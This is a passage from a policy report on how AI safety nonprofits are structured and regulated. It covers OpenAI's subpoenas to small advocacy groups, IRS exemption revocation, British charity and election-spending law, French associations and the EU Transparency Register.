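OpenAI's questions about Musk were reasonable, given its counterclaims. Its demand for everything about SB 53 was unreasonable because it covered Encode's conversations with legislators even if Musk had no part in them. Kwon's point about negotiation explains the wording, but a tiny nonprofit still has to pay someone to negotiate. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to cover the groups' legal fees. None of this proves that OpenAI's leaders set out to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy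 Lee thought they might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, though he wasn't sure that was any better.

The court has ruled on discovery about Musk's bid for OpenAI, but there is no known ruling on the subpoenas sent to the nonprofits. Quartz's *Elon Musk asked Mark Zuckerberg to help in bid for OpenAI* gives OpenAI's account of a July order that treated the bid as relevant to the case. The court reconsidered in August after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to collect. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge blocked further requests about the bid and any involvement by Meta, saying they had to wait. The Future of Life Institute still received a subpoena on October 2.

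Encode refused to produce any documents and told OpenAI that it received no funding from Musk. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Encode heard nothing more. Kwon later said that the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. Calvin estimated that having free lawyers had saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

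The Midas Project also avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted, but its founder, Tyler Johnston, says the subpoena made it "kind of" uninsurable. He applied for legal insurance afterward and every insurer refused, with at least one citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Only his account is public, but an insurer would have an obvious motive to avoid a group that a company with large legal resources had just subpoenaed.

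OpenAI's relations with its critics weren't entirely hostile. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that PICO California, a member of a coalition pressing the company over its restructuring, won a $450,000 grant from the OpenAI Foundation. The grant placed no special limits on PICO's advocacy, and the group planned to stay in the coalition.

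### How the IRS examines and revokes an exemption

An examination by the IRS can do a charity more lasting damage than a subpoena. Marquez (2026), in *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits*, an explainer from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes three tools:

- In a compliance check, which is voluntary, the IRS reviews the forms a group has filed and may decide to audit it.
- In an audit, it can examine the group's books and question its officers and staff. Election work, too much lobbying or private benefit can lead to one.
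- In a criminal investigation, it can use surveillance and search warrants, and may recommend prosecution.

Marquez notes that audits and criminal investigations of nonprofits are relatively rare. After an audit, the IRS may change nothing, propose to reclassify a public charity as a private foundation, or propose to revoke its exemption.

A charity that disagrees with a proposed revocation generally has 30 days to appeal within the IRS, and it keeps its exemption while that appeal is pending. If it loses, it has 90 days to take the case to the Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims or the federal district court in Washington. The IRS can date a revocation back to when the violations began, though donors who gave before the public announcement can normally keep their deductions. While a court case continues, the law protects an individual's deduction only for gifts of up to $1,000 in total,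 so a donor planning to give the example group $500,000 would probably wait for the ruling.

Revocation would hurt a social welfare organization much less, because its donors get no deduction anyway. An ordinary LLC or PBC has no exemption to lose, although the IRS can still audit its taxes.

Section 7217 of the tax code bars the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members from asking the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. IRS employees must report such requests to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. A willful violation carries up to five years in prison, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would bring any prosecution. The law also doesn't cover members of Congress, who can openly ask the IRS to investigate a group by name.

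### The pressure of 2026

On August 27 the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were planning to revoke the tax exemptions of left-leaning groups. It said they were reviewing the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, among others, and wanted to finish much of the work before the midterm elections.

Two Democratic senators responded within a week, according to *Wyden and Warnock Probe Political Targeting of Non-Profits By Trump Officials* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). In their letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), they asked the Treasury for any such plan, the names of the people behind it and a list of contacts with the IRS about particular taxpayers. They also noted that IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano had testified earlier in the year that the president's attacks on his critics had "no influence" on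 the agency.

The senators linked the reported plan to a September 2025 directive in which President Trump told the IRS and other agencies to act against the funding of domestic terrorism. They objected that the directive treats political opinions, such as "anti-capitalism", as signs of terrorism. The FBI and the IRS have reportedly begun a joint effort to investigate nonprofits suspected of supporting domestic terrorism.

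In April, two House Republican committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asked the Treasury and the IRS to examine tax-exempt groups with ties to the Chinese Communist Party, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations* (2026). Their request on September 23 was more closely related to AI. Nomani and Mizell (2026) report in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* that the chairmen asked the IRS to investigate groups they accused of spreading Chinese disinformation against American data centers. ICNL's *Letter to IRS to Investigate and Revoke Tax Exempt Status* notes that this request cited reports by OpenAI and the Bitcoin Policy Institute.

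Smith goes further in NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*, where he says he has traced Chinese money to groups organizing protests and calls on the Treasury to revoke those groups' tax exemptions. The Treasury could lawfully act on evidence that a group had broken the tax rules, but opposing data centers doesn't break them.

That same month, senior defense officials attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of AI safety groups' staff and donors have come from the movement. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes one official calling the movement's ideology "dangerous" and describes the attacks as a way to discredit concern about AI risk. The quoted remarks don't mention taxes.

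The directive, the committee chairmen's requests and Smith's investigations are official actions. The Treasury plan is unfinished and comes from a press report, and the attacks on effective altruism are rhetoric. None of the organizations named in the senators' letter is an AI safety group. The lack of a known IRS examination is only modestly reassuring, because the IRS can't disclose its audits and a group under audit might not want its donors to know. An AI safety group that takes foreign money and campaigns against data centers has the most reason to worry.

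### What precautions would cost the example group

The sums below are planning assumptions, based where possible on the group's average cost of $200,000 per employee. An insurance broker and a lawyer would have to supply real quotes.

| Precaution | What it does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Orderly records | Makes searches cheaper and gives an auditor evidence of lawful spending | A quarter of one employee's time, or $50,000 a year |
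| Annual legal check | Finds problems with lobbying, private benefit or donor records early | 30 hours at $500, or $15,000 a year |
| Insurance | Pays for lawyers, within the policy's limits | Perhaps $20,000 a year, plus the deductible |
| Reserves | Cover three months of spending if donors hesitate | $200,000 a year for five years, or one fewer employee |
| Separate lobbying affiliate | Keeps its campaign spending out of the charity's accounts | About $105,000 a year in donors' lost tax savings under the even split, plus its own administration |

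The first four would cost $285,000 a year, about 7% of the budget, until the reserve reached $1 million, and $85,000 a year after that.

The group should buy insurance before it publicly criticizes a developer, since Johnston's experience suggests that it may not be able to afterward. It should also check that the policy covers the cost of answering a subpoena in someone else's lawsuit. Ordinary coverage for directors may not, because nobody has accused the group of doing anything wrong.

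A good records policy sets dates for deleting drafts and old messages that the group has no legal or research reason to keep, though the group loses some of its history as a result. The group must stop deleting relevant material as soon as it expects a lawsuit or an investigation, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. Staff should keep work off their personal phones, since OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin and Johnston personally as well as their organizations.

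A separate affiliate offers less protection from subpoenas than founders might hope. If the two organizations share staff and an email system, a request to the affiliate about the disclosure bill could easily lead to the charity's records too. Separate systems would help, but a policy director who works for both would still know about both organizations' work and might have to testify about it.

The group can't promise absolute secrecy, but it can promise to warn a developer or former employee of a subpoena, where the law allows, so that they have time to object. Keeping that promise takes almost no effort, and the group should put it in its access contracts.

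## Forming an organization in Britain or the European Union

English law sets no fixed limit on how much a charity may spend campaigning for an AI law, although the campaign can't be the reason the charity exists. An American group that finds American rules too strict, or the political climate too hostile, could therefore do some of its work in Britain, but American lobbying limits would still apply to American charitable money spent there.

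### Campaigning by a British charity

The Charity Commission registers and supervises charities in England and Wales (Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own regulators). Its *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* defines political activity as trying to win or prevent a change in the law, or in a public body's policy or decisions, in Britain or abroad. A charity may do this to further its charitable purposes, but it can't have a political purpose, make political activity its "continuing and sole activity", or support a party or candidate.

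The Charity Commission would refuse to register an organization set up to oppose a new airport runway, but it would accept an environmental group that tried to change airport policy as part of its wider work. By the same reasoning, it would presumably refuse a group founded to win an AI disclosure law, but a charity founded to advance research and public education on AI safety could campaign for that law.

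A charity may spend all its money on political activity for a time. In one of the Commission's examples, a charity that preserves a village spends everything it has on fighting a large development, and its trustees regularly review whether to continue.

The American formula limits the example group to spending $350,000 a year on lobbying. An English charity with the same budget could spend $600,000 a year on a disclosure bill without setting up an affiliate, as long as its testing and research continued and its trustees reasonably expected the campaign to help. It could also tell supporters how their member of Parliament had voted, in order to change that member's mind.

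The English definition of political activity is broader than the American definition of lobbying because it includes attempts to influence government agencies. A group whose only activity was urging agencies to adopt stricter AI rules might qualify as a charity in the United States but not in England. Neither definition covers persuading an AI company to change its practices.

English trustees have no formula to cite if someone complains. The Commission found that some charities had been too cautious and censored themselves, as many American boards do. Funders have more freedom, though, because English law doesn't put private foundations in a separate class. A British foundation can pay for a charity's campaign on a bill if the campaign serves the foundation's own purposes.

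### Companies without charitable status

In Britain, a group that exists to change the law can form a company limited by guarantee. Instead of shareholders, it has members who promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it fails. Charities use this form too, but a company that is not a charity can make political change its main purpose. Companies House, the public register, shows the company's directors and accounts but not its donors.

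The Charity Commission requires an organization with entirely charitable purposes to apply for registration as a charity, so founders who don't want to register have to give their company at least one purpose that isn't charitable.

British donors get no tax relief on gifts to a campaigning company. Suppose someone who pays income tax at 45% gives £1,000 to a charity. The charity claims another £250 from the government under the Gift Aid scheme, and the donor gets £312.50 back. The charity ends up with £1,250, and the donor has spent £687.50. If the donor gave that £687.50 to a campaigning company instead, the company would receive 55% of what the charity received.

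A community interest company is a poor alternative for campaigners. It must benefit the community and lock its assets to that purpose, and a special regulator oversees it. It can sell services and, if it has shareholders, pay them limited dividends. But political campaigning doesn't count as a community benefit under the regulations unless it is incidental to other work, and donations don't qualify for Gift Aid. The form would better suit a business that tests AI models than a group that wants a bill passed.

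### Spending near elections

Electoral law applies to both charities and companies. According to the law firm Stone King, it covers public campaigning that people could reasonably regard as intended to help particular parties or candidates, including those who favor certain policies. A group that spends more than £10,000 on such campaigning across the UK must register with the Electoral Commission, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Political Parties* (2026). Staff time counts toward the total, and at an assumed $1.30 to the pound, £10,000 pays for less than a month of one employee's time at the example group.

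A charity can follow all the Charity Commission's rules and still have to register with the Electoral Commission as a non-party campaigner. The Charity Commission's *Charities, elections and referendums* warns that this may happen if the charity's material indicates which candidates or parties support its policies. A table of candidates' views on AI regulation could easily indicate this.

UK election spending rules cover the year before a general election, even though nobody may know the election date when that year begins. The regulated period for the July 4, 2024 election began on July 6, 2023, according to the Institute for Government's *How is election spending regulated in the UK?* The prime minister didn't call that election until May 22, 2024. An AI group could have campaigned for ten months before learning that the spending limits applied.

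Britain's spending limits for non-party campaigners are low by American standards. Bates Wells' *New spending limits for non-party campaigners* gives separate figures for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which add up to £762,130, or about $990,000. Public First spent roughly 15 times as much on one New York congressional primary. A British group faces lower limits if its campaign appears to promote only one party.

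American funders can fund almost none of this work. A foreign organization may spend no more than £700 on regulated campaigning in Britain, and a registered campaigner can't accept more than £500 toward it from a foreign donor. The rules may soon change. In September 2026 the government asked the Electoral Commission to review the spending limits and announced a new team to look at third-party campaigning, according to *Protecting UK democracy from hostile actors and foreign interference* (2026), a post by MHCLG, the ministry responsible for elections.

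Outside elections, British groups disclose less about their lobbying than American ones. Britain's statutory register covers consultants who lobby ministers and the most senior civil servants for paying clients, but not a group's own staff.

### The forms British AI groups chose

Anyone looking up these groups at Companies House needs their legal names. ControlAI's *Privacy Policy* gives its legal name as Secure Future Research Ltd. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience operates through Alpenglow Group Limited, and Companies House's *Alpenglow Group Limited* lists the centre's co-founder Angus Mercer as a director since November 2019. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) uses its own name. Companies House's *Centre for the Governance of AI* shows that it formed its British company in August 2024, after it had been part of Effective Ventures.

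All three are companies limited by guarantee, and none describes itself as a British charity. Their work is very different.

| Group | What it mainly produces | What it has asked for | Could it be a charity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Draft bills, videos and briefings for lawmakers | New laws to control superintelligent AI | Probably not |
| GovAI | Research papers and fellowships | A flexible British regulator for advanced AI | Probably |
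| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Advice to government on extreme risks | A national system for reporting AI incidents | Probably |

ControlAI probably needs a non-charitable form to pursue its aims. English courts refused charitable status to an organization that wanted to end all animal experiments, partly because only a change in the law could achieve that. ControlAI's aims seem to depend on legislation in the same way. It says on its *About Us* page that it has written draft bills for both Britain and the United States, where it operates as a 501(c)(4).

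In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 200 parliamentarians, and more than 110 British lawmakers joined its coalition, according to its founder, Andrea Miotti, in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* credits the group with leading two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government bill in March 2026. It also compared ControlAI's recruitment of lawmakers with that of eight other British campaigns, and rated further funding as likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Recruitment is much easier to measure than influence, though, and a lawmaker can sign a statement without doing anything more to get a law passed.

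GovAI's work would fit charity law fairly easily. In 2025 its research team grew from 11 to 17 people, and 74 people took part in its fellowships (GovAI, 2026). Its proposal for a new regulator counts as political activity in England, but that proposal was one of dozens of GovAI publications. A policy institute can also qualify, since the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, registered as a charity in September 2025 with the purpose of advancing education on public policy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience could probably make a similar case.

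Other AI groups did register, including the London Initiative for Safe AI, which became a charity in January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance Safe AI London Ltd*. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, has been a charity since 2022 and has a policy on political activity, according to the Commission's *Governance Cooperative AI Foundation*. The same source shows that the tax authority hadn't recognized the foundation for Gift Aid. As in the United States, becoming a charity and getting tax relief for donors are separate steps.

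### A French association

Two people can form a nonprofit association in France under a 1901 law. They write its rules, declare it to the local prefecture and publish a notice in the official journal. The association can then hire staff, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its members can't share its profits. Belgium has a similar form, the ASBL, which suits groups that want an office near the EU institutions in Brussels.

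A French association may campaign for new laws and faces no spending limit like the American one. Its donors get tax relief only if its work is of general interest and of a kind that the tax code lists, such as science or education. Individuals can take 66% of a gift off their income tax, up to a ceiling based on their income, so a €1,000 gift costs the donor €340. A research group would have a much better claim to this relief than a group that mainly lobbied.

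An association that is unsure of its status can ask the tax authority in advance, and if the authority doesn't reply within six months, the association may treat that as approval. An association that receives more than €153,000 a year in gifts that qualify for tax relief must publish its accounts and hire an auditor. It must also record money from abroad separately, which an association with American funders should plan for.

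### The EU Transparency Register

The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission run a public register of groups that try to influence EU law or policy. Registration is nominally voluntary, but a group usually has to register before it can meet a commissioner or senior official, speak at a public hearing in the Parliament or get a long-term pass to the building. Groups from outside the EU can register too.

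The EU Transparency Register requires groups to disclose information about their lobbying but doesn't limit how much they do. Each registered group lists the EU laws and policies it tracks and the staff who work on them, and agrees to a code of conduct. A group that doesn't represent commercial interests must also disclose its budget and main sources of funding, and name any donor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of its budget.

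That rule could expose donors whose names American law keeps private. If the example group itself registered in Brussels, it would have to name anyone who gave more than $400,000 of its $4 million. If a European subsidiary registered instead, it would probably list the American charity as its funder rather than the original donors.

Some European groups disclose their funders anyway. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, names the Dreamery Foundation, which helped pay its baseline costs for five years, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, an American charity that funds one of its programs. Dreamery has also backed political parties in the Netherlands and Germany, which American private foundations are not allowed to do.

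### How the example group could open a British arm

The example group could use the same structure as GovAI, an American public charity that owns a British company limited by guarantee. The group could give its British company $500,000 a year, or about £385,000, enough to pay two or three researchers. A British office wouldn't guarantee access to unreleased models, which even the UK AI Security Institute gets only by voluntary agreement.

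The parent charity would have to treat this money as a grant for specific charitable work. It should approve a plan and budget, sign an agreement that lets it stop payments, check the recipient against sanctions lists and collect reports on the spending. It would also report its foreign spending on Schedule F of its annual return. Under British data protection law, the company would need an approved contract before sending job applicants' details to the American office.

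Lobbying in Britain would still count against the parent charity's American allowance, because the IRS ruled in 1973 that influencing foreign legislation is lobbying. If the charity made an unrestricted grant and the British company spent $150,000 of it lobbying Parliament, the charity would have only about $200,000 left for the American disclosure bill. The group's 501(c)(4) affiliate could pay for the British lobbying instead.

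A private foundation that wants to fund the British company directly can either supervise the grant as it would a grant to a 501(c)(4), which rules out lobbying, or get written advice from a qualified tax adviser that the recipient is equivalent to an American public charity. The adviser has to apply American tests, so a British charity that had just spent a year mainly on political activity could fail even though English law allowed that activity.

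Large sums still cross the Atlantic despite these checks. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience general support* records a recommended grant of £4 million over three years. Open Philanthropy also promised to match up to £3 million that the Centre raised elsewhere. If the Centre raised the full £3 million, it would have £10 million, 70% of it from Open Philanthropy. That dependence wouldn't change the Centre's legal status, because English law has no public support test. However, an American adviser judging the Centre's equivalence might have to take it into account.

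Individual Americans generally can't deduct a gift they send directly to a British group. They can deduct a gift to the group's American parent if the parent keeps control of the money, as a fiscal sponsor must. An intermediary can also serve donors in several countries. Forethought, for example, takes gifts through Giving What We Can, so its donors can get tax relief in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands.

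Forming a new company makes sense for the example group only if the group plans to keep staff in Britain. If it just wants a study of how a disclosure law would work there, it can pay an existing British charity to do one and avoid the cost of a second set of directors and accounts. If it wants Parliament to pass such a law, it should look first for British donors, whose money isn't subject to American lobbying limits.
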